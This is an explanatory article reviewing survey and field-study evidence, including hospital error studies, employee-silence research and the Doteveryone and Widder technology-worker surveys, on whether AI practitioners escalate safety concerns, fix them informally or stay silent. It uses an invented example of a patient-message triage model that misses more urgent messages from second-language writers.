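# Survey evidence on whether AI practitioners escalate concerns or handle them informally

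## What a practitioner can do after noticing a risk

AI practitioners research, build, test, deploy or manage AI systems as their job; the term excludes employees who only use AI tools. Practitioners often learn that a system is faulty or dangerous before customers or regulators do, because they run the tests and read the logs. Researchers have tried to find out what practitioners do with that knowledge through surveys of technology workers and field studies of other workplaces where mistakes have serious consequences, especially hospitals.

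In this field, a concern is a practitioner's belief that a system, or a decision about it, may cause harm or break a rule. Escalation means passing the concern to someone with authority to act on it, through a recognised route that creates a duty to respond. Informal handling means dealing with it outside such routes, for example by talking to peers, fixing the fault quietly or working around it. Silence means having a concern and telling nobody who could act on it. Practitioners' behaviour is less clear-cut than these definitions, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence.

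### An invented example

In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that reads patients' messages to their doctors and marks the urgent ones. In the final test, the model misses 40 of 1,000 urgent messages, or 4%, and passes because the company's limit is 5%. An engineer then splits the results by whether the writer is a native speaker of English. The model misses 27 of the 900 messages from native speakers (3%) and 13 of the 100 from everyone else (13%). It is more than four times as likely to miss an urgent message from someone writing in a second language, but the overall rate hid this because so few of the messages came from that group.

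*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes real systems that failed in the same way. In the *Gender Shades* study, three major facial-recognition classifiers did far worse on women of colour. Another model, which allocated extra medical care, used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed the problem even though they were already worried about bias.

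Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, describe the standard model of the whistleblowing decision, which dates from 1985. In this model, a person becomes aware that something is questionable, decides whether to react, and then chooses what to do. Later work added a fourth step, the organisation's reaction.

Before reacting, the engineer has to judge whether the matter is serious. She can rule out bad luck fairly easily. If the true miss rate for second-language writers were also 3%, she would expect about three misses in 100, and thirteen would be very unlikely. It is harder to judge whether the gap is tolerable, and people get this wrong too. Most pulse oximeters, the devices that clip to a finger to measure blood oxygen, are far less accurate on darker skin. Kroll and colleagues note that earlier studies had found the error and deemed it acceptable.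 The US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert until 2021.

She also has to decide whether the problem is hers to raise. Another team chose the data, a product manager set the 5% limit, and someone in legal approved the release. When many people contribute to an outcome, each of them has an excuse, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, draws on existing studies to argue that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a professional community where they could submit hard choices for scrutiny.

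The engineer has numbers to support her concern, but many concerns have less evidence behind them, such as a sense that a colleague picked the test set to make the model look good. Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018), in *Making soft intelligence hard*, interviewed 165 staff at three academic hospitals and found that people who doubted whether a concern could withstand harsh scrutiny were likely to keep it to themselves. One professor thought staff were fairly comfortable reporting a wrong dose but "completely uncomfortable" reporting a colleague's behaviour.

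### From silence to an outside body

Say she decides that the gap is serious. The cheapest response is silence, since the model has passed and the release is on Thursday.

The engineer could talk to a colleague. This is informal handling if he maintains the training data and can add more messages from second-language writers. If he can only sympathise, the concern has not reached anyone able to act. A hospital clerk described the same situation to Martin and colleagues, saying that co-workers share a grievance and bicker about it, but "it's just gossip". The engineer could also retrain the model on rebalanced data without telling anyone. This counts as informal handling because she has dealt with the fault, even though it looks like silence to others.

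Her other options all involve somebody with more authority. She could tell her line manager, use a formal channel such as an incident report, a release review or an ethics hotline, or go to an outside body such as a regulator. Whistleblowing, in the narrow sense, is reporting serious wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, inside or outside the organisation. The protection is against retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job, pay, equity or reputation for raising a concern, and the law gives it only to some reports. Academic researchers tend to use the word more widely. The definition that Vandekerckhove and Phillips treat as standard covers any disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to act on them, which could include a chat with one's boss.

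People often raise a concern more than once. Vandekerckhove and Phillips coded advisers' notes on 868 people who had raised a concern at work and phoned Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, in 2009 and 2010. On the first attempt, 52% of the 868 went to their line manager, 22% went to higher management and 7% confronted the wrongdoer directly. Of the 484 (55.8%) who tried again, only 14% went to their line manager on the second attempt, while 33% went to higher management. About four in five of all 1,516 attempts were made inside the organisation.

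People whose managers fixed the problem at once had little reason to ring an advice line, so the sample is skewed and the figures probably exaggerate how often a first attempt fails. They also cannot show how common silence is, because the analysis left out callers who had only thought about speaking up. Only 1.2% of the wider sample of 1,000 cases came from science and technology. The order in which people raised concerns is the more useful finding. They started with someone close to the problem and moved towards recipients who were more independent of it, often without any plan to become whistleblowers. An earlier American interview study, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite, found that many had become whistleblowers "almost by accident", after a manager they trusted did nothing or turned on them.

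People usually take a concern to their line manager first, and this step is the hardest to classify. In the British coding, telling a manager counts as raising a concern, while telling a colleague typically does not. *Blowing the whistle during the first wave of COVID‐19*, a study of nurses in Quebec, treats an email to a superior as internal whistleblowing, in the same category as an incident report. In a survey of National Health Service staff in England and the wider UK, cited by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 52.3% had first raised their concern with a line manager informally and 7.3% had done so in writing. The share counted as having escalated to a manager would therefore be about 60% if informal reports are included and about 7% if only written ones are.

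One workable test for telling escalation from informal handling is whether the conversation gave the manager a duty to respond. If company policy says safety concerns go first to line managers, who must log and answer each one, then telling the manager is escalation even if the engineer puts nothing in writing. If an engineer mentions over coffee that the second-language numbers look a bit off, the concern has been handled informally, because the manager can forget it without breaking any rule. A survey with a single "told my manager" option records both cases as the same answer.

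### What informal handling does well and what it loses

Not every fault needs a formal report. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* (Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) drew on about 910 hours of observation in 19 English intensive care units. In one case, a doctor picked up the port of a patient's central line without disinfecting it, and a nurse said, "I'll get you a wipe for that". This dealt with the risk in seconds without embarrassing the doctor. Corrections like this generally kept practice safe, and staff could also respond more strongly, with a sharp word, a private talk or a public scolding. When one doctor kept ignoring reminders to wash his hands, a senior nurse contacted the medical director. The nurse said the doctor was scrupulous about it the next day.

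The engineer's equivalent would be a gap she finds three weeks before release, in code she owns, and traces to a mislabelled batch of data. She corrects the labels in an afternoon and reruns the test, and the gap closes. No patient has been harmed and no other team uses the batch, so an incident report would add little but delay. Fixing the problem without a report is acceptable partly because the stakes are low, but also because the fault was hers to fix and she could check the repair.

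Fixing a problem quietly can have drawbacks. Suppose an engineer finds too few second-language writers in a set of training messages and corrects the data without telling anyone. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools save every version of the code automatically, while decisions about goals and requirements are recorded, at best, in ad hoc documents. The version history will therefore show the engineer's change but may not show her reason for it, and a colleague who wants a faster training run could later undo it without knowing why it was made. If four other teams train on the same messages, each may fix the fault in its own work without anyone learning that the shared data are the source. Tarrant and colleagues call this effect "containment", because the local problem is solved but the wider organisation loses the chance to learn from it. A written record isn't enough by itself,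 since Kroll and colleagues also warn that documentation can become a ritual nobody uses, but teams need one to compare what they find.

An engineer who fixes a problem quietly may also make a decision that belongs to someone else. For example, retraining might cut the misses among second-language writers from 13 to 7 in 100 but raise those among native speakers from 27 to 36 in 900. The overall rate would then be 4.3%, still under the limit. Six fewer second-language writers would have an urgent message overlooked, but nine more native speakers would. That may well be the right trade, but it is a decision about who bears the risk, and the engineer would have made it alone, without the authority to do so, and no one would have to answer for it.

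Informal correction also depends on who is correcting whom. Tarrant and colleagues watched a nurse offer a sterile gown to a consultant, who declined it, and the procedure went ahead without it. Martin and colleagues heard that staff who get used to resolving problems locally can come to tolerate problems they should not. At one hospital, colleagues had often discussed a clinician's competence and pointed out her errors as they worked, but they hesitated to take formal action because her career was at stake.

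### Speaking-up conditions and formal governance

How a practitioner responds plausibly depends on speaking-up conditions, meaning whether the workplace makes raising a concern feel safe and whether it makes doing so feel worthwhile. Feeling safe is close to the much-studied idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Raising a concern may not feel worthwhile even when it feels safe, because an engineer who expects a kind hearing but no action has little reason to speak up.

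Formal governance consists of written policies, named owners, required reviews, risk registers and reporting channels for AI risk. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a risk register as a record of risks and their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. They list it among common risk governance tools, along with incident reporting, assigning responsibility and protecting whistleblowers. They add that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how such policies work in practice.

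A workplace can have a reporting channel that nobody trusts or that some staff cannot use. In *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, which covers seven hospitals, one health professional reports that a senior executive ordered staff to stop recording unsafe workloads in the reporting system. A support worker in the same study could not use the system because they lacked computer skills. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), an account of interviews with AI and software engineers, describes a similar problem in AI work. The engineers could readily name risks and the safeguards they would like to add, but worked under deadlines and tick-box procedures in what the researchers call "compliance theatre".

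People can also speak openly but have no way to influence the decision. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold. Kroll and colleagues cite this case to show that people need protected channels and real influence over the outcome, as well as permission to dissent. Sometimes people cannot find a channel at all. A nurse in the Quebec study asked everyone how to officially report a lack of protective equipment, and no one could tell her.

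The table lists what one would expect from each combination. These are hypotheses to test against the evidence, not findings.

| | Formal governance in place | Little or no formal governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Good speaking-up conditions** | Practitioners escalate most serious concerns and fix small faults informally. Silence is rare. | Plenty of talk with peers and managers, and fast repairs. Few records, and the outcome depends on which manager hears. |
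| **Poor speaking-up conditions** | Few reports arrive, mostly on safe subjects. Workarounds and silence are common, and the low count can pass for low risk. | Silence is the usual response, with some quiet fixes. A few people resign or go to an outside body. |

Even in the top left-hand cell, a concern may not be acted on. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a review of research on health organisations, found that they commonly disregarded concerns or left them unaddressed. Kroll and colleagues think that whether a concern is acted on depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. The invented company, for example, might have a rule that no model ships if it misses more than 10% of urgent messages from any group. The engineer would then only have to report the miss rate, rather than win an argument two days before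 the release.

Formal governance can also make it harder for people to speak up, which the table doesn't show. The hospitals that Martin and colleagues studied had plenty of channels for raising concerns, and their leaders wanted to hear from staff. People still held back because a report would oblige them to produce evidence and might set off proceedings against a colleague. If that is common in AI companies, adding a channel could lead practitioners to go back to handling some concerns informally.

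Two results would count against these expectations. If frightened teams made as many serious reports through formal channels as candid teams did, feeling safe to speak up would matter less than most writers on the subject assume. If candid teams without a formal channel got their concerns to an accountable decision-maker as often as teams with one, formal governance would be adding little. To test this, a researcher would need to measure both how safe people feel speaking up and whether they have a formal channel, then ask the same people what they did about an actual concern, since what people say they would do is a weaker guide.

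## What hospital and workplace studies found about silence and workarounds

### Why better-led hospital units had more errors on record

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, now a management professor at Harvard, joined a team of researchers counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected well-run nursing units to have fewer errors, but they had more. Her explanation has influenced much of the later research on speaking up at work.

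Edmondson's 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, as summarized by Psych Safety, covers eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports from staff. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 (55%) filled in a survey about their unit and its manager. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, visited each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

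Among the eight units, those whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly tended to have higher error rates. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the units are in the same order on both measures and about 0 means there is no relation. Staff ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships had almost the same correlation with error rates. The blind ranking of openness also matched the error rates closely, apart from one unit.

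Edmondson's explanation was that errors are recorded only if they come to light, and that staff in open units let more of theirs come to light. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient days and 80% of them come to light, while another makes 30 and only 20% do. The first will have 16 errors on record and the second will have 6. A hospital director who saw only the records would worry more about the first unit, even though it makes fewer errors.

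The best evidence for this comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. If good leadership affects reporting more than it affects error-making, it should correlate most strongly with errors known only because somebody volunteered them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for those errors and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no link with leadership, so the better-led units probably did not just have patients more prone to them.

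A direct measure of staff's willingness to report gave weaker evidence. It correlated only 0.55 with the error rate, too low to rule out chance with eight units. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light, so she could not say whether the open units were any safer. Her results do, however, undermine the habit of treating a low count of reports as good news.

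Units within the same hospital could differ starkly. Edmondson's later paper, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), quoted a nurse who said that with such toxic drugs "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse on another team in that hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson told Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that the difference arose within small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. It had little to do with the culture of the whole organisation. An average for a whole hospital or company could therefore hide differences between teams.

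### Measuring psychological safety

In her 1999 paper, Edmondson used a survey to measure this difference between teams. She studied an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, under the pseudonym Office Design Incorporated. She first sat in on meetings and interviewed staff, and based some of her survey questions on what they told her. She then surveyed 53 teams, including sales, manufacturing and product development teams. Of the 496 people she asked, 427 (86%) replied, from 51 teams. Two or three managers from outside each team who used its work also rated how well it learned and performed.

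To measure psychological safety, she asked members to rate seven statements from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"):

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- Members can bring up problems and tough issues.
- People on the team sometimes reject others for being different.
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- It is difficult to ask other members for help.
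- Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my efforts.
- The team values and uses my particular skills and talents.

Three of the statements describe an unsafe team, so researchers reverse the answers to those, and a 2 for "held against you" becomes a 6. The team's score is the average of its members' scores, which makes sense only if teammates broadly agree. Psych Safety's summary of the results, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.39, meaning that roughly 39% of the variation in people's scores was between teams and the rest was within them. No other team measure in the study had a higher intraclass correlation.

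Teams with more psychological safety did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour when team members rated that behaviour, and 35% when outside managers did. The lower figure is the better guide, because members who like their team may rate it highly on everything.

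Psych Safety also reports that, during follow-up visits, members of a team that stained furniture thanked colleagues who pointed out drips on a finished part, although they had once looked for faults to hold against each other. They also showed parts to outsiders without saying what worried them, to get an unprompted second opinion. A publications team had the same resources as two similar teams but scored 3.9 on psychological safety, while the other two scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team said the leader did not want to know when things went badly.

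Edmondson had predicted that people would also speak up more if they thought their team could do something useful with the information. She measured this belief, which she called team efficacy, with statements such as "Achieving this team's goals is well within our reach." It added very little once she had taken psychological safety into account. But neither these statements nor the seven on psychological safety cover whether managers act on what a team reports, and even a highly capable team can have a manager who never does. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that people worry about being punished but not about being ignored.

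The survey also covered only one company at one moment, so it cannot show that safety caused the learning. Edmondson thought the two probably reinforce each other, since a team becomes safer when it lets someone take a risk without punishing them. The link with speaking up also appears elsewhere. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted whether its members did so.

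### Nurses who fixed the problem and told nobody

People also keep problems to themselves for reasons that have little to do with fear. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and later interviewed 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse. Their figures come from observation and do not depend on anyone's memory or candour.

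The researchers saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, where something a nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something was in the way. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what it took to keep caring for the patient and took no further action. One night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues, which presumably left the other unit short.

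Only 7% of responses did anything about the cause, and Tucker and Edmondson counted even drawing attention to the problem. In one case, an intensive care nurse had moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him in his specialised bed, which the intensive care unit needed back. A cancer nurse returned the bed, but also rang the other unit's manager to explain what had happened and prevent a repeat. She began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. Not every such call would oblige anyone to respond, so the true rate of escalation was probably below 7%.

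These nurses were diligent and cared about their work. Nine out of ten of those observed for a full shift stayed an average of 45 minutes afterwards without pay. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths: nurses took personal responsibility for solving problems, worked in units with no slack, and had the freedom to manage without a supervisor nearby. Most of the nurses who discussed working around obstacles in interviews found it gratifying, and 70% of interviewees believed their manager expected them to cope alone.

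A nurse who spends time fixing problems alone has less time to report their causes, so the same problems come back and need more quick fixes. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that nurses lost 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift this way. They suggest that the ideal employee for an organisation that wants to learn is a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the manager and the department that caused it.

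### What office workers kept from their bosses

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is the best-known interview study of silence itself. Its 40 interviewees were full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Most were fairly young, and they worked in fields such as finance, consulting, new media and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. That figure is the share of people who had ever felt this way, not the share of concerns that went unraised, so it would include someone who had raised 50 concerns and withheld one.

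Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, and 14 about problems with how the organisation worked. Eight mentioned ethical or fairness issues. Twenty-six of the 34 believed colleagues knew about the same issue and felt equally unable to raise it.

When Milliken and colleagues asked people why they had stayed silent, many gave more than one reason. Twelve said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship, and ten thought speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Others pointed to their own inexperience or to a hierarchy that discouraged junior staff from talking.

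Employees have some reason to fear being labelled troublemakers. Milliken and colleagues describe how a person with that label loses colleagues' trust, then gets left out of discussions, and then struggles to do work that depends on other people's cooperation. Their career suffers even though nobody has formally punished them. A research engineer said he had avoided offending one partner because that partner gave him access to a lot of information. Rules against retaliation can stop a company from sacking someone, but they can hardly force colleagues to keep sharing information.

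People may hold back even when nobody has threatened them. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes interviews that she and James Detert analysed with more than 230 employees of a large multinational technology company. Staff withheld ideas for improvements as well as bad news. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, traced this to taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They used the interviews to identify the beliefs, a survey to check how widely people held them, and two further studies to develop measures of five of them. A reader's summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five:

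- The boss probably identifies with the thing you want to criticise.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up has negative consequences.

These measures helped predict silence beyond what other factors explained. People probably learn such rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches, and bring them to each new job, so even a manager who has never punished anyone for speaking up may hear few concerns.

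Larger surveys suggest that holding back is common in the general workforce, though less so than the interviews might imply. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) reports that 42% of 439 full-time employees surveyed withheld information when they had little to gain or something to lose. The rate did not differ significantly by gender, education or income. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

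### Fear and futility

Most of these reasons involve fear (the expectation that speaking up will do harm) or futility (the expectation that it will do no good). Detert and Burris (2016) argue in *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?* that leaders' attempts to encourage candour often fail to address these feelings and sometimes make them worse.

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a calculation of expected costs and benefits, which makes it easier to see why the two need different remedies. Let *p* be the chance that speaking up changes the outcome and *B* the value of that change to the speaker. Let *q* be the chance of being punished, *C* the cost of the punishment and *e* the effort of speaking up. Speaking up is then worthwhile if

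*pB* > *qC* + *e*

Suppose *B* is 10, *C* is 20 and *e* is 1 for an employee who sees a 5% chance of changing anything by speaking up and a 30% chance of being punished for it. Her expected benefit is 0.5 and her expected downside is 7, so she says nothing. If her company removes all risk of punishment, the downside falls to 1, which is still more than 0.5. If it instead leaves the risk unchanged but raises her chance of changing something to 50%, the benefit rises to 5, which is still less than 7. She speaks up only if the company does both, which makes the benefit 5 and the downside 1.

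Real people are not this calculating. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily recall information that confirms their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. But the example shows how a company could spend heavily on a confidential hotline and get few extra reports because its staff had stopped expecting an answer.

When staff are afraid to speak up, confidentiality, protection from retaliation, and managers who admit their own mistakes can help. When staff think speaking up is futile, someone with the power to act has to respond, and staff have to see the result. Tucker and Edmondson treat addressing fear and addressing futility as separate tasks for managers. One nurse, whose account gave no sign of fear, told them that staff on her floor used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

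The remedies can also conflict. An anonymous report protects its author, but the recipient may be unable to ask follow-up questions or explain what happened next, so the author may conclude that nobody read it. Milliken and colleagues suggest an ombudsman outside the normal hierarchy who would know the employee's name but keep it confidential, though they did not test the idea. The case for treating fear and futility separately rests mostly on interviews and on reasoning like the example above, not on experiments that tried one remedy without the other.

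Some people, such as junior employees, are both easier to punish and easier to ignore. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. As NYU Stern reports, they found that feeling powerless relative to others at work was a key reason for silence.

### What carries over to AI work

Much of this should apply to AI practitioners, who also work in small teams under particular managers, depend on colleagues for information, and can often patch a fault faster than they can report it. Kroll and colleagues say that workers in information technology will recognise "no bad news" cultures and relentless rush work, which are also common preconditions of industrial disasters. Rush work kept Tucker and Edmondson's nurses from reporting causes.

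Edmondson's warning about low counts also applies to AI companies. A company that receives three internal safety reports in a year may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. Edmondson could begin to distinguish between these explanations because investigators read the charts as well as collecting reports. An AI company would need a similar independent check, such as having outsiders rerun a sample of tests and compare their findings with what staff had reported.

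The comparison is weaker where harm is uncertain. Edmondson's 1996 paper opens with a bag of lidocaine hanging where a bag of heparin should have been. Once a nurse noticed, anyone could confirm the mistake by reading the label. A practitioner who suspects that a model will give dangerous advice in rare conversations may have only a handful of odd outputs to show. Many such people would stay silent if they believed they needed solid data before speaking. Psychological safety may matter more for them than for nurses. In HR Magazine, Edmondson cites research on American manufacturing and service companies by Enno Siemsen and colleagues, which found that psychological safety helps people speak up when they lack confidence in what they know.

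Speaking up can feel more pointless when the harm takes longer to appear. A patient who gets the wrong drug may react within hours, and staff learn that the nurse who spoke up was right. A flawed AI model may harm strangers a year after release, through a product that another company built on it. Until then, the person who objected has no evidence of being right, and colleagues may remember only that the launch was late.

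Many AI concerns are also about decisions that break no law. A medication error violates a standard that everyone on the ward accepts, whereas releasing a model after brief testing may be legal and within company policy. An employee who objects is disagreeing with a decision, much as nine of Milliken's 40 interviewees disagreed with company policies but kept quiet. A misconduct hotline may have no category for such an objection, and whistleblower law may not protect the person who raises it. Hospital studies of drug errors are therefore weak evidence of how often practitioners would escalate a lawful but risky decision, or of who would have to answer them if they did.

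## Two early surveys of technology workers, from 2019 and 2023

In 2018, Google employees successfully petitioned against Project Maven, a contract to provide AI to the US defence department. The contract was legal, so they were objecting to a decision, whereas the hospital studies mostly dealt with errors. The petition made headlines, but nobody knew how often other technology workers had similar concerns or what they did about them. The British think tank Doteveryone surveyed technology workers about this in 2019. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Swarthmore College published a further study in 2023, using a survey and interviews.

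### Who answered Doteveryone's survey

*People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports a survey of 1,010 people in technology jobs across the British economy. Respondents had to hold a role on the government's list of digital, data and technology professions, such as developer, data scientist or product manager. Ipsos ran the survey and, according to its short technical note, *Technology Professionals Survey*, drew respondents from an online panel and took about ten minutes of their time. The mix of roles "fell out naturally", which suggests that Ipsos set no quotas. Without quotas, a panel with too many web developers or too few data scientists would produce a sample with the same imbalance.

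Miller and Coldicutt give separate percentages for people working in AI but do not state how many there were. They report that 16% of the AI group had left a company over a decision they thought harmful, and that only 53 people in the whole survey had done so. Even if all 53 worked in AI, the group could not have had more than about 340 members, and it was probably much smaller. In a group of 100, for example, 16% would be 16 people. With numbers this small, chance alone could shift the AI percentages considerably.

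### What they had seen and what they did next

The survey asked whether anyone at work had made a decision about a technology that respondents felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Of the 1,010 respondents, 287 (28%) said yes, as did 59% of those in AI.

The question set no time limit, so it covered whole careers. This may partly explain why 47% of senior managers and executives said yes, more than twice the rate among junior staff, though senior people also attend more of the meetings where companies make such decisions. The question also covered very different kinds of harm. One respondent said a product "was not properly tested" before its launch, a problem a manager could act on. Another complained of "too much technology less communication between people", which is harder to report as a specific incident.

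The survey then asked the 287 what they had done, and they could give more than one answer:

- 51% raised the concern with colleagues.
- 47% raised it with a manager or human resources.
- 29% reported it to an external body.
- 18% left the company.
- 10% did nothing.

Miller and Coldicutt conclude that the vast majority of people act on their concerns. That is true if talking to a colleague counts as acting, but a colleague may have no power to change anything. The share who told a manager, human resources or an external body was between 47%, if everyone who went outside had also told a manager, and 76%, if nobody did both. So between 24% and 53% told none of them. The rate of escalation could be even lower, because the survey did not separate formal reports to a manager from passing remarks. The figure of 29% for going to an external body also seems high, given that callers to the British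 whistleblowing charity made about four in five of their attempts to raise concerns inside the organisation, so some respondents may have interpreted "external body" broadly.

Even the lowest of these estimates is far above 7%, the share of problems for which hospital nurses did anything about the cause. Observers in the hospitals counted every missing sheet and late delivery, whereas Doteveryone's respondents recalled decisions that had bothered them enough to remember. They may also have been more likely to remember the times they acted.

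People tend to say they would do more than they report having done. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked how they would respond if their organisation decided to work on various military uses of AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, 225 of the 306 people asked were opposed to others working on them. Of those 225, 75% said they would actively avoid the project, 69% would express their concern to a superior involved in the decision, and 61% would sign a petition. 1% would do nothing. Autonomous weapons are an extreme case and the two surveys had different respondents, so the gap between 69% here and 47% in Britain is only suggestive. A gap in this direction is to be expected, since telling a survey that you would confront your boss carries no risk.

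### How many left, and how many were satisfied

Of the 287 people who had seen a decision they thought harmful, 18% left their jobs. Those who left made up 5% of all 1,010 respondents. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that 18% of respondents had left their jobs, which is more than three times the correct figure.

| | All respondents | People working in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen a decision they thought could do harm | 28% | 59% |
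| Left a company as a result, out of those who had seen one | 18% | 27% |
| Left a company as a result, out of the whole group | 5% | 16% |
| Had their concern satisfactorily resolved, out of those who reported one | 79% | 93% |
| Wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products | 63% | 81% |
| Saw revenue and growth as the greatest barrier to considering consequences | 15% | 23% |
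| Saw a lack of interest, their own or colleagues', as the greatest barrier | 8% | 15% |

Miller and Coldicutt take the high satisfaction rates as a sign that internal processes often work where they exist. But the 79% covers reports to outside bodies as well as internal ones, and the published results do not show whether people had used a formal process or spoken informally to a sympathetic manager.

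The AI figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Of every 100 people in AI who had seen a harmful decision, 27 left. Even if all 100 had reported their concern, only about seven would have been dissatisfied with the result. At least 20 of the 27 must therefore have reported nothing or left despite being satisfied. Some may have reported one problem and resigned over another, since the survey asked about all such occasions together. Others may have considered leaving to be the resolution. Either way, the 93% figure is weak evidence that AI companies were handling concerns well.

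### What people relied on to judge consequences

Technology workers ranked anticipating a product's social consequences as the lowest priority in their work. Miller and Coldicutt found that when workers did think about consequences, they relied most on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches. According to Packt Hub's account of the results, 38% relied on the internet and 35% on colleagues, while somewhat fewer relied on formal sources (29% on company policy and 27% on industry standards).

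Someone relying on a moral compass may find it hard to persuade a manager who disagrees, and a written policy at least gives them both something to refer to. Many respondents seem to have wanted that kind of help. Practical methods and resources for considering consequences appealed to 78%, and the same share were interested in a single framework for governing innovation. Asked for the most effective way to make companies consider consequences, respondents overall most often chose government regulation, but those in AI most often chose company policies. Only 2% of all respondents chose a voluntary commitment, such as a Hippocratic oath for technologists.

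### Engineers describe their own concerns

Doteveryone's survey counted people who told a manager, but it could not show why some concerns led to a change and others to a resignation. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) used open questions to investigate this in *It's about power*. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and let the engineers decide what counted as ethical. They then asked what each person did, how the matter ended, and what made it easier or harder to act.

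They advertised the survey on Twitter, on software engineering message boards, in chat channels about software ethics, on the blog of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, and at a developer meetup. Between May and August 2022 they received 115 responses, and they interviewed 21 of the respondents for an average of 41 minutes each. Most respondents were men, most lived in North America or Europe, and they had been coding for an average of 17 years. Only one interviewee was working for a "Big Tech" company at the time. The researchers did not set out to recruit AI practitioners, though most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind.

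Seventeen people wrote about military uses of their work, most often software for flying drones autonomously. Fourteen wrote about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. One sign-up form recorded what users typed before they submitted it, and one shopping site displayed false warnings that stock was almost gone. Another system tracked how well grocery stockers stayed on task. A few people mentioned environmental damage, lost jobs or inequality.

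Widder and colleagues also sorted concerns by how much of the organisation's business they called into question, from a bug, to a deliberate feature, to an entire product, to the organisation's reason for existing. Broader concerns were harder to resolve.

One software consultant spotted and could explain both a bug and a problem with a feature that a client wanted, but the people in charge wanted a solution only for the bug. The bug affected the safety of construction cranes. He reported it after several prominent crane accidents, when everyone was anxious about the simulations, and a big investigation traced it to a data entry error. The feature was for an insurance project, where the client wanted the software to round down the coordinates of people's properties, which could have denied some of them flood insurance. He suggested that the software answer "maybe" for homes near a boundary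 so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, so he quit.

A concern about a company's whole business may not be worth raising. One engineer had no objection to his own work on fraud prevention, but his company made payday loans. He thought objecting to the loans would amount to asking the founders to close the company, and concluded, "It's not really a concern you can raise."

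### From technical fixes to resignation

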